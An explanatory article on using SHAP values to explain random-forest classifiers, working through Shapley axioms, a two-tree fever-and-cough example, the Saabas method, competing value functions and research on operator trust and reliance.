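# Using SHAP values to explain random-forest classifiers: how tree explainers work, what their plots show, and what they do for operator trust

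## Random-forest classifiers and what it means to explain one

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a machine-learning model's output. It divides a single prediction, such as an 85% risk of disease, among the model's inputs, giving each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the result. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, building on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game. SHAP works on any kind of model but is especially fast on models made of decision trees, such as random forests. People in finance, medicine and many other fields use random forests to sort cases into classes such as "fraud" and "not fraud". A model that does this is called a classifier, and its inputs, such as a patient's age or the size of a payment, are called features.

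### One tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. Each split compares one feature with a threshold and sends the case left or right, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's output. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, trace a case whose features 0, 1 and 2 have the values 3.4, 0.2 and 2. The test at the top of the tree (the root) is whether feature 1 is at most 0.5. It is, so the case goes left, where the test is whether feature 2 is at most 1.33. It isn't, so the case goes right and reaches a leaf. The tree doesn't use feature 0 for this prediction, although its other half does split on that feature.

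The leaves get their values from training. The learning algorithm starts with all the training cases at the root, finds the split that best separates the classes, and repeats the search on each side. It usually judges splits by Gini impurity, which is zero when a node holds only one class and highest when the classes are evenly mixed. When the splitting stops, the class proportions among the training cases in each leaf become the tree's estimate for any new case that lands there. If 100 training patients reached a leaf and 80 of them had the disease, the leaf's output is 80%.

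A node's cover is the number of training cases that reached it. Cover has no effect on the prediction, but it records how common each branch was in training. Some versions of SHAP use it to weight the branches at a split on a feature whose value they treat as unknown.

### From one tree to hundreds

A single tree is readable, but it tends to fit the quirks of its training data. The statistician Leo Breiman addressed this by growing many slightly different trees and combining them. In *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), each tree gets its own training set, drawn from the original cases with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. At each node, the algorithm picks a small random group of features and looks for the best split among those only. It grows each tree to full size without pruning.

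It may seem odd to handicap the trees like this. Breiman's justification is an upper bound on the forest's error rate:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1 - s^2)}{s^2}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the trees, meaning how far they favour the right class over its closest rival on average, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between them. Somewhat weaker trees can therefore make a better forest, provided that they make different mistakes. Breiman thought the bound was probably loose, but his experiments point the same way. On a letter-recognition task the individual trees were wrong 19.8% of the time and a forest of 100 of them 3.5%. On 1,000 German credit records the gap was smaller, 33.3% against 24.4%. (These comparisons flatter the forest a little, since its trees are weaker than one carefully grown tree would be.)

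The drawback is that nobody can read the resulting forest. scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier*, the standard implementation in Python, grows 100 trees by default with no limit on their depth. *Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression* (Breiman, Cutler and colleagues, 2024), the manual for the R package randomForest, gives a default of 500 trees. Suppose each tree grown on the German credit records has 150 leaves. A tree of yes-or-no tests has one split fewer than it has leaves, so 500 such trees contain 74,500 splits.

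Tracing one applicant through the forest doesn't help much either. Each applicant follows one path through every tree, and at eight tests per path that makes 4,000 comparisons, many of which test the same feature against different thresholds. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) say that printing the decision path is unhelpful for ensembles of many trees, and Breiman himself called a forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation.

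### Soft and hard votes

Random forests commonly combine their trees' outputs in one of two ways. In a hard vote, which is Breiman's original definition, each tree votes for one class and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. In a soft vote, the forest averages the class proportions from the leaves and predicts the class with the highest average. The two methods can give different predictions. Suppose three trees put the probability of fraud at 90%, 40% and 40%. The average is 57%, so a soft vote predicts fraud. Only one of the three trees votes for fraud, so a hard vote predicts no fraud.

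scikit-learn uses the soft vote, and its user guide, scikit-learn's *randomized tree ensembles*, notes the departure from Breiman. The R package uses the hard vote. It will also return "probabilities" on request, but the code, in Debian's copy of *predict.randomForest.R*, shows that these are vote counts divided by their total. So 85% from scikit-learn is an average of leaf proportions, while 85% from randomForest means that 85% of the trees voted for the class.

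With default settings, the difference between averaging leaf proportions and counting votes mostly disappears. Both packages keep splitting until the leaves are pure or nearly so, and when every leaf proportion is 0 or 1, the two methods give the same result. The difference returns when someone limits the depth of the trees or sets a larger minimum leaf size, as scikit-learn's documentation advises for saving memory. Averaging also makes a forest less work to explain, because an average of the trees' outputs is easier to break down than a count of their votes.

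### Attributions and importance scores

A feature attribution is a number that represents how much of a prediction to credit to an input feature, and it can be positive, negative or zero. An explanation of this kind deliberately leaves out most of what the forest does, replacing 4,000 comparisons with 24 numbers. Laberge and Pequignot note that for an opaque model there is no ground truth about how much credit each feature deserves, so nobody can check an attribution against the right answer. Researchers have instead argued about which properties a fair division of credit ought to have.

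Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation addresses why the model made one prediction, such as flagging a particular payment. A global explanation summarises the model's behaviour over many cases, which is more useful to a developer or an auditor than to someone deciding whether to approve a single payment.

Long before SHAP, forests had global importance scores, which give each feature one number for the whole dataset. One adds up the reduction in impurity from all the splits on a feature and averages the total over the trees, though according to scikit-learn this favours features with many distinct values. A cruder score counts how many times the trees split on the feature. Breiman's permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases that a tree did not train on and records how much the error rises. He tried it on the voting records of 435 members of the US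 Congress, with 16 votes as features and party as the class. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a forest that used only that vote did about as well as one that used all 16. This is a finding about the whole dataset, and it does not explain why the forest classified a particular member as a Republican. The R package has a casewise version, which counts how often shuffling a feature makes the forest misclassify a given case. But computing it requires the case's true class, which a person deciding a new case doesn't know.

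### Operators, trust and reliance

An operator is someone who decides individual cases while consulting the model's output, such as a fraud analyst or a clinician. Many people hope that explanations will lead operators to trust the model. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, Lee and See (2004) argued that trust guides people's reliance on automation when a complete understanding of it is impractical, as it surely is for a forest of 500 trees.

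Trust is different from reliance. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) follow Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude, roughly a user's belief that the system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, the act of using the system's output. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do, such as how far they move an initial estimate towards the model's advice.

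Trust and reliance can exist without each other. A clinician with a heavy workload may follow a model she doubts. In an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and others, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Studies of explanations have often blurred the distinction. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan reported that certain explanations increased trust, but they measured the share of cases where people went along with the machine, which is reliance. Hao-Fei Cheng and others measured trust with a survey scale and found that their explanations had no effect on it, so the two results don't conflict.

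More reliance is not always an improvement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100. An analyst who accepts every output will be right 90 times, possibly more often than she would be alone, but she has over-relied on the model in the other ten cases and shown no ability to spot its mistakes. If she overrules it in some of the 90, she under-relies. A useful explanation has to help her tell the correct outputs from the incorrect ones, and a higher score on a trust questionnaire is no evidence that it does.

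### A forest of two trees

Real forests are too big to work through by hand, so consider one with two trees and two features. It adapts an example from Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, who treated the two trees as separate models. The trees estimate a patient's risk of a disease from Fever and Cough, each of which is either present or absent. Each tree trained on 400 patients, 100 with each combination of symptoms. (In a real forest the resampling would make these counts uneven.)

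Tree A splits on Fever first. The 200 patients without fever go to a leaf that outputs 0%. The tree then splits the 200 with fever on Cough. The 100 without a cough go to a leaf that outputs 0%, and the 100 with both symptoms go to a leaf that outputs 80%.

Tree B splits on Cough first. The 200 patients without a cough go to a leaf at 0%. The tree then splits the other 200 on Fever, sending the 100 who have only a cough to a leaf at 10% and the 100 who have both symptoms to a leaf at 90%.

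The forest takes a soft vote, so its output is the average of the two trees.

| Fever | Cough | Tree A | Tree B | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| present | absent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| absent | present | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| present | present | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Average over all patients | | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |

(With a hard vote, a patient with both symptoms would get 100%, since both trees vote for disease, and everyone else would get 0%.)

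For a patient who has both symptoms, the forest's output is 85%, against an average of 22.5%, so there are 62.5 percentage points to explain. Removing each symptom in turn and measuring how far the output falls overstates their combined contribution. Without the fever the output would be 5%, a drop of 80 points, and without the cough it would be 0%, a drop of 85. These drops total 165 points rather than 62.5 because most of the risk appears only when both symptoms are present, and this method credits it in full to each of them.

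The layout of the trees doesn't show how to divide the 62.5 points between Fever and Cough either. Tree A has Fever at the top, but its output depends on both symptoms in exactly the same way, and a tree with Cough at the top could have given the same predictions. Tree B does add something extra for Cough, but only 10 points for a patient who has no fever.

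## How Shapley values divide a prediction among features

Dividing the 62.5 points is hard because how much each symptom adds depends on whether the other is present. The same problem arises when people earn money as a group, since a person who adds a lot to one group may add little to another.

Shapley's solution appeared in *A value for n-person games* (1953, reprinted online in 2009), a paper on game theory. Shapley wanted to determine how much playing a given game is worth to a player, because game theory needs such values to analyze games that depend on other games. He assumed that players can transfer their winnings to one another, and that a list of what each possible group of players could earn captures everything relevant about the game.

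For a classifier, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The list of earnings becomes the value function $v$, where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. A feature's Shapley value in this game is its SHAP value. A forest can't take "cough unknown" as an input, so we have to choose how to compute $v$, which the next section covers. For the two-tree forest, a simple average is enough, so $v(\text{Fever})$ is the average output for training patients who have a fever, with or without a cough.

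### Four conditions and a formula

Papers on explanation usually list four conditions for a fair division. (Shapley had three, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* sets out, because his version of efficiency also covered dummies.) Laberge and Pequignot explain them by treating the players as employees and their shares as salaries:

- Efficiency: the salaries add up to what the company earns with all its staff, minus what it would earn with none. For the forest, the attributions must add up to the 62.5 points.
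- Symmetry: two employees who would add the same amount to every possible team get the same salary.
- Dummy: an employee who never adds anything to any team gets nothing.
- Linearity: someone who works for two companies gets two salaries, neither of which depends on their performance at the other company. If a lawsuit cuts a company's profits by some factor, every salary falls by the same factor.

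Only one rule satisfies all four:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, and the sum runs over every subset $S$ of $N$ that excludes feature $i$. The term in square brackets is $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$, the change in the output when $i$ is added to $S$.

If the features are added one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are added before $i$. There are $M!$ possible orders, and in $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!$ of them the members of $S$ come first, then $i$, then the remaining features. $\phi_i$ is therefore $i$'s average marginal contribution over all the orders. With three features, the weights are 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each $S$ containing one other feature, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both. With 24 features, the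 sum has more than eight million terms per feature, so SHAP needs a special algorithm to be fast on trees.

### The two trees by hand

Two features can join in only two orders. These are the values of $v$ for the patient with both symptoms:

| Known symptoms | Tree A | Tree B | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Fever | 40% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Cough | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Fever and Cough | 80% | 90% | 85% |

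In tree A, if Fever joins first, it raises the output from 20% to 40%, and Cough then raises it to 80%, so Fever gets 20 points and Cough gets 40. If Cough joins first, the numbers swap. Each feature averages 30 points over the two orders.

In tree B, if Fever joins first, it adds 20 percentage points and Cough adds 45. If Cough joins first, it adds 25 and Fever adds 40. Averaged over the two orders, Fever gets 30 points and Cough gets 35, which add up to the 65 points between 25% and 90%.

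The forest's output is the average of the two trees' outputs, so by linearity its SHAP values are the averages of theirs: 30 points for Fever and 32.5 for Cough, or 62.5 in total. Calculating the values from the forest column of the table gives the same answer. This property is useful for a forest of 500 trees, because a program can explain each tree separately and average the results.

We can also get these numbers by separating what each symptom contributes alone from what the two contribute only together. In tree A, learning about the fever alone moves the output by 20 points, and so does learning about the cough alone. The remaining 20 of the 60 points appear only when both symptoms are known, and each symptom gets half of them. In tree B, fever alone adds 20 points, cough alone adds 25, and knowing both adds another 20, again split equally. For any group of features, the rule takes what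 the group adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups and splits it equally among the members.

### From games to classifiers

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, started from this equal split and proved that it gives the Shapley value. They were responding to explanation methods that hide one feature at a time, and their counterexample is "1 OR 1". Hiding either 1 leaves the answer certain to be 1, so these methods assign no importance to either input. (Hiding the symptoms one at a time has the opposite problem of giving them too much credit.) With both inputs hidden, the chance that the answer is 1 is 3/4. Knowing either input makes the answer certain, and the Shapley value divides the increase of 1/4 equally, giving 1/8 to each.

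Their 2009 version retrained the classifier on every subset of the features. The 2010 version keeps the original classifier and averages its output over the possible values of the hidden features, treating all values as equally likely. It also samples orders of the features at random instead of going through all of them.

Lundberg and Lee extended this work in a 2016 precursor to SHAP, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). The full version came a year later. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that six existing methods all produce explanations of the same form. One was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single case. The shared form is a sum:

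$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Each $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is known and 0 if it isn't. In SHAP, $\phi_0$ is the base value, which is the model's average output. Lundberg and Lee asked which explanations of this form have three properties.

Local accuracy requires the base value and the attributions to add up to the model's output, so it is the same property as efficiency. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the case to get an attribution of zero. This is mostly a formality, and all six methods already satisfied it. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution stays the same or increases, whichever other features are known, the feature's attribution does not decrease.

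### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Once someone has chosen a value function $v$, exactly one rule for dividing credit meets the theorem's conditions.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline the standard proof from Shapley's conditions. The proof starts with a simple game worth one point if every member of some group is present and nothing otherwise. Players outside the group are dummies, so they get zero. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them equal shares of the point. Any other game is a weighted sum of these simple ones, and linearity then determines every player's share. Tree A, measured from its base value, is 20 times the game that requires only Fever, plus 20 times the game that requires only Cough, plus 20 times the game that requires both.

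Lundberg and Lee relied on a different proof, by the game theorist Peyton Young. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) showed that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, which Lundberg and Lee call consistency. They left symmetry out of their own list as redundant, but this seems to be a mistake. A rule that always adds Fever before Cough, whatever the model, gives Fever 20 and Cough 40 in tree A, and Fever 20 and Cough 45 in tree B. The rule satisfies efficiency because these numbers add up, and consistency because neither symptom's attribution can fall when its marginal contributions rise. Only symmetry excludes the rule, because it favors one symptom over the other.

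None of this determines the value function $v$. Lundberg and Lee limit their result to "a given simplified input mapping", which amounts to a given value function. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several value functions in use in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. These can produce very different attributions for the same prediction, and Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That goes too far, since people who agree on $v$ still get a definite answer about how to divide the credit. But the theorem doesn't show that SHAP values are the only fair explanation of a prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi also note that the conditions apply to $v$ and not necessarily to the model, so a feature the model never uses can still get credit under some value functions.

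### The Saabas method and its inconsistency

Users of random forests already had a quicker way to explain single predictions. Ando Saabas (2014), in the blog post *Interpreting random forests*, imagined a fraud analyst who wants to know why a forest flagged a transaction. His method records the average output of the training cases at every node, then follows the transaction down each tree. Whenever the average changes, the feature that the tree has just tested gets the credit. The forest's attributions are the averages over its trees. (Saabas came up with this independently and later learned of an academic paper that described the same method.)

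The attributions add up to the prediction, as they should, but the method considers only the order of the splits on the patient's path through each tree. In tree A, the average rises from 20% to 40% at the Fever split and then to 80% at the Cough split. In tree B, it rises from 25% to 50% at the Cough split and then to 90% at the Fever split.

| | Tree A: Fever | Tree A: Cough | Tree B: Fever | Tree B: Cough |
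|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

Cough matters more in tree B. Its marginal contribution is 5 points higher than in tree A whether it joins first or second, yet its Saabas attribution drops from 40 to 25. Fever's marginal contributions are the same in both trees, yet its attribution doubles. Lundberg and colleagues designed SHAP for trees to remove this inconsistency, which they attribute to the use of a single order. More precisely, the inconsistency arises because the order depends on the tree, since the Fever-first rule also uses a single order and is consistent. Saabas's method gives the entire joint part to the feature lower in the tree, which is Cough in tree A and Fever in tree B.

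Saabas also described this problem in a later post, *Random forest interpretation* (2016), using a model whose output depends on whether exactly one of two features is present. The first split leaves the average output at 0.5, so all the credit goes to the feature used in the second split. He called this "clearly wrong" and added an option to his software that credits the two features jointly.

It's less clear how much this matters in a real forest. In the two-tree forest, the errors cancel. Averaging the Saabas attributions gives 30 for Fever and 32.5 for Cough, exactly the SHAP values, because each symptom gets the joint 20 points once. The errors should partly cancel in larger forests too, since the random choice of candidate features at each node varies the order of the splits. They won't cancel if the trees usually split on one feature before another.

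Lundberg and colleagues did find a difference in practice, using a model that scored the sentiment of tweets about airlines. For each of 2,928 tweets, they took the feature that an attribution method ranked as most negative and replaced its value with one from another tweet. Sentiment scores rose most when SHAP picked the feature. But the model used boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so the advantage over Saabas's method might well be smaller in a random forest.

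### Do people divide credit this way?

Lundberg and colleagues also checked whether SHAP's division of tree A matches people's intuitions. They showed the tree to 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, without selecting for expertise in machine learning. They told them that a person's risk of a disease had risen from 20 to 80 after the person was found to have a fever and a cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most popular answer was 30 and 30. A smaller group gave more to Fever, which the tree tests first, and fewer still gave more to Cough, as the Saabas method does.

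This is very weak evidence for SHAP. Half each is the obvious way to divide 60 points between two symptoms, and people might choose it without thinking about the tree. Any rule with efficiency and symmetry would also give half each, because the two symptoms play identical roles in tree A. Tree B would have been a better test, because SHAP gives 35 and 30 there while an equal split gives 32.5 each, but the workers saw only tree A. None of them used the attributions to make a decision, so the study provides no evidence about whether SHAP helps an operator.

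Two earlier studies by Lundberg and Lee were a bit more demanding. In one, 30 people explained a sickness score that was 5 with either a fever or a cough but only 2 with both. In the other, 52 people divided a $5 prize among three men who had scored 5, 4 and 0, where the highest score alone had determined the prize. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers were much closer to SHAP than to LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. The prize task at least calls for an unequal split, but it involves only three men, not a prediction from hundreds of trees.

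### Do the conditions suit explanation?

The conditions might be wrong for explaining a model even if people liked the results. Efficiency, symmetry and dummy are fairly easy to motivate. Štrumbelj and Kononenko interpreted each of these three in terms of explanations, but didn't do so for linearity.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object to linearity in particular. They argue that the sum of two games isn't especially meaningful, and quote Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's game theory textbook, which calls the condition "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without linearity, the Shapley value is no longer unique. One alternative gives dummies nothing and every other player an equal share. Kumar and colleagues concede that this alternative would be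 useless for a model that just adds up its features, where linearity seems necessary for meaningful numbers.

Their main example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. For a case with the values 1, 2 and 50, the output is 100. If any value is unknown, the expected output is zero. The Shapley value therefore gives each feature a third of the 100 points, regardless of how large the feature's value is.

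Sundararajan and Najmi criticize how people use the Shapley value, but they support its linearity. They argue that an attribution forces the model into the form of a sum, so it should preserve any sums the model already contains. This argument suits a soft-vote random forest well, because the forest's output is the average of its trees' outputs. A rule would be hard to defend if its explanation of the forest differed from the average of its explanations of the trees.

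Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that an explanation of one model can be justified without considering how the rule behaves on unrelated ones. The conditions need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of the game in question, meaning versions of it with some of the players left out.

Young's theorem is a stronger reply because it derives linearity from efficiency, symmetry and consistency instead of assuming it. Young thought that the key requirement, that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, was only slightly stronger than the dummy condition. It's hard to see why an explanation should violate this requirement. If a feature adds as much as before in every situation, an analyst learns nothing about it from a change in its credit, such as Fever's jump from 20 to 40 under the Saabas method.

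Efficiency and symmetry are enough to produce the equal thirds, because the three features are interchangeable in $v$. The same two conditions produce the 30 and 30 in tree A. Dropping linearity therefore wouldn't change either split, and Young's theorem doesn't make the equal thirds any more informative. Someone who objects to these answers has to give up efficiency or symmetry, choose a different value function, or stop requiring a single number per feature and report the joint part separately, as Saabas's software can.

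## What it means for a feature to be absent

A decision tree needs a value for each feature it tests, so computing $v(S)$ requires some way to fill in values for the absent features. A simple average was enough for the two-tree forest because every combination of symptoms was equally common in its training data. When features are correlated, the attributions depend on the method used, and sometimes a different method changes which feature ranks first.

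### Four value functions

In the formulas below, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the case to explain, $X$ is a random case from the population, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features.

Conditional SHAP averages the model's output over cases that match $x$ on the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

If we know only that a patient has a fever, $v$ is the average output for patients with a fever. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way in 2017.

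Interventional SHAP (also called marginal SHAP) fixes the known features at the patient's values and draws the rest from background data, a sample of other cases $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(n)}$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S, b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

In practice, a program marks every background patient as having a fever, leaves their other features unchanged, runs the model on these altered records and averages the outputs. This breaks any link between fever and the other features, but the absent features stay linked to one another because their values in each record come from a single patient.

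Single-baseline SHAP uses one comparison case $b$ instead of a sample:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

Sundararajan and Najmi propose this version under the name Baseline Shapley. Averaging its attributions over all the background cases gives the interventional SHAP values. The user has to choose the comparison case $b$, which can be useful. For example, if $b$ has the same age as a rejected loan applicant, age gets an attribution of zero.

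Path-dependent SHAP needs no background data, because it uses the cover stored in the tree. Let $v_t(S)$ be the value at node $t$, which has cover $n_t$ and child nodes $l$ and $r$. At a leaf, $v_t(S)$ is the leaf's output. At a split on a known feature, it is the value at the child to which the patient goes. At a split on an absent feature, it is a weighted average of the two children:

$$v_t(S) = \frac{n_l}{n_t}\,v_l(S) + \frac{n_r}{n_t}\,v_r(S)$$

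The value at the root is $v(S)$. Lundberg and colleagues introduced this method as a fast way to estimate conditional SHAP, but its assumptions about the features were unclear. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked, Lundberg replied by email that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree", which describes the algorithm more than it describes any population of patients.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the conditional and interventional value functions are identical when the features are independent. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the path-dependent function then matches them too. The earlier results for the two-tree forest, 30 for Fever and 32.5 for Cough, therefore hold under all three. Single-baseline SHAP gives different values. With a patient who has neither symptom as the baseline, it divides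 the 85-point increase in the forest's output into 40 for Fever and 45 for Cough.

### Two symptoms that usually occur together

Suppose 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% have only a cough. The model outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, so its average output is 32. Two trees can compute this function, one that splits on Fever and then Cough, and one that splits in the reverse order. For a patient with both symptoms, the output is 48 points above the average, and SHAP divides those points between Fever and Cough.

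| | Conditional | Interventional | Path-dependent, Fever first | Path-dependent, Cough first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$(none) | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $v$(Fever) | 64 | 40 | 64 | 40 |
| $v$(Cough) | 64 | 40 | 40 | 64 |
| $v$(both) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| SHAP value of Fever | 24 | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| SHAP value of Cough | 24 | 24 | 12 | 36 |

$v(\text{Fever})$ is 64 under conditional SHAP, because 80% of patients with a fever also have a cough, and 40 under interventional SHAP, because half of all patients have a cough. Both methods treat the two symptoms alike, so each divides the 48 points equally between fever and cough.

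Averaging over single baselines gives the same interventional result. If the baseline is another patient with both symptoms, each symptom gets 0 points. If the baseline patient has neither, each symptom gets 40. If the baseline patient has only one, the symptom that patient lacks gets all 80. Weighting these values by how common each kind of patient is gives each symptom 0.4 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 24 points.

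Path-dependent SHAP gives more credit to whichever symptom is at the top of the tree. In the Fever-first tree, a patient known only to have a fever goes to the fever branch, where 80% of the training patients had a cough, so the value is 64. For a patient known only to have a cough, the algorithm can't choose a branch at the root. It weights each branch by one half, because half of the training patients had a fever, and the value is 40. This calculation doesn't use the fact that 80% of patients with a cough have a fever. In effect, the algorithm computes the conditional value for fever and the interventional value for cough.

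Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the path dependency issue. At a split on an absent feature, the weights depend only on how many training cases went each way, regardless of the known features. They address this by training small models at each split to predict the branch from the known features, using a single shallow tree that imitates the original model. With the three predictors per split they suggest, each split needs eight models, so the forest described earlier, with 74,500 splits, would need 596,000.

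### Same predictions, different explanations

The two trees make the same prediction for every possible patient, yet one explanation gives Fever three times as many points as Cough and the other does the opposite. As with the Saabas method, the differences partly cancel in a random forest. If a share $p$ of the trees splits on Fever first, Fever gets $12 + 24p$ points, which is 24 when the forest is evenly mixed and about 31 when 80% of the trees start with Fever. An uneven mix is likely if one symptom is a slightly better predictor, because trees will split on it first whenever both symptoms are candidates for the root.

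One might hope that training would settle which of two equivalent trees is the real one. Filom and colleagues constructed an example in which it barely does. Their model has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the two trees have nearly equal impurity after the first split, so a learning algorithm could easily produce either. In one region, which contains 27% of the cases, the model outputs 1 against an average of 1.74. Their numbers give these attributions for any case in that region:

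| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $X_2$ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $X_1$ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The top feature depends on which tree the algorithm happened to grow. This could also matter legally. Filom and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover, note that US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision.

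*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) presents a pair of equivalent trees in which the same feature's path-dependent SHAP values differ even in sign, at +4.25 in one tree and −1.25 in the other. Its interventional SHAP value is 1.5 in both. More training data doesn't fix this, because the algorithm combines the proportions stored in the tree in the wrong way. Those proportions approach the true ones as the training set grows, but the first tree's SHAP value stays near 4.25.

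Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with boosted trees, repeating each setting 100 times. When two features were correlated at only 0.3, path-dependent SHAP's error did not shrink as the sample grew, while the error of their own method, which uses background data, fell substantially. The errors were noticeably larger with eight features correlated at 0.7. Path-dependent SHAP was somewhat less accurate even with uncorrelated features, because the counts at each node come only from the training cases that reached it.

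They then compared the methods on 96 real datasets, using the separate effects and interactions that make up SHAP values. In 33 of the datasets, the path-dependent method gave leading effects an importance that differed from the full-data answer by more than 30%. Gaps that large appeared in 18 datasets with a background sample of 50 cases, and in 9 with a sample of 100. In a dataset on income, the full-data method found that being of prime working age slightly raised the prediction for husbands and had a near-zero or slightly negative effect for wives. The path-dependent method showed no effect for either.

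These were boosted trees with at most five levels in the 96-dataset comparison, so the figures may not carry over to random forests.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Conditional and interventional SHAP agreed in the last example only because the two symptoms played identical roles. A second model, applied to the same patients, ignores Cough and outputs 80 for anyone with a fever and 0 for everyone else. Its average output is 40, so each method has 40 points to divide between the symptoms for a patient with both.

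Under conditional SHAP, learning only that the patient has a cough raises the expected output from 40 to 64, because 80% of patients with a cough have a fever. If the fever is already known, the cough adds nothing. Cough therefore gets 12 points, the average of 24 and 0, and Fever gets 28. Under interventional SHAP, Cough gets 0 and Fever gets all 40.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a more extreme case, in which two features always have the same value and the model uses only the first. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between them. This doesn't violate the dummy condition, because knowing the second feature changes $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi want a stronger condition, under which a feature the model never uses gets no credit.

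Path-dependent SHAP assigns zero to a feature that a tree never splits on, but random forests often make redundant splits. If Cough is the only candidate feature at the root, the tree will split on it, because it helps to predict fever, and then split on Fever in both branches. The finished tree's output doesn't depend on Cough, but Cough's path-dependent attribution is still 12 points, the same as under conditional SHAP.

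Conditional SHAP is also difficult because it requires estimating the conditional distribution. The simplest estimate averages over the training cases that match on the known features, which can fail when the features are continuous because there may be no other patient with exactly this blood pressure or exactly this weight. The only matching case is then the patient herself, so $v$ jumps to the final prediction as soon as any one feature is known. Whichever feature joins first gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share.

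Sundararajan and Najmi applied conditional SHAP to a linear model that used three of the ten features in records of 442 diabetes patients. The method gave credit to the seven unused features, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide that.

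They also claim that conditional SHAP violates linearity, so that the explanation of a forest isn't the average of the explanations of its trees. This seems to depend on how one sets up the comparison. In their example, they explain each of two functions using only the feature that appears in it, then explain the sum using both. If both features are players in all three explanations, one feature gets 11.25 from the first function, 2 from the second and 13.25 from the sum, as linearity requires. But a program must then consider every feature in every tree, whereas with interventional SHAP, as Filom and colleagues point out, it can skip the features on which a tree doesn't split.

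### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, they assumed that the features were independent and used interventional expectations instead in their general-purpose software. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether this was a flaw.

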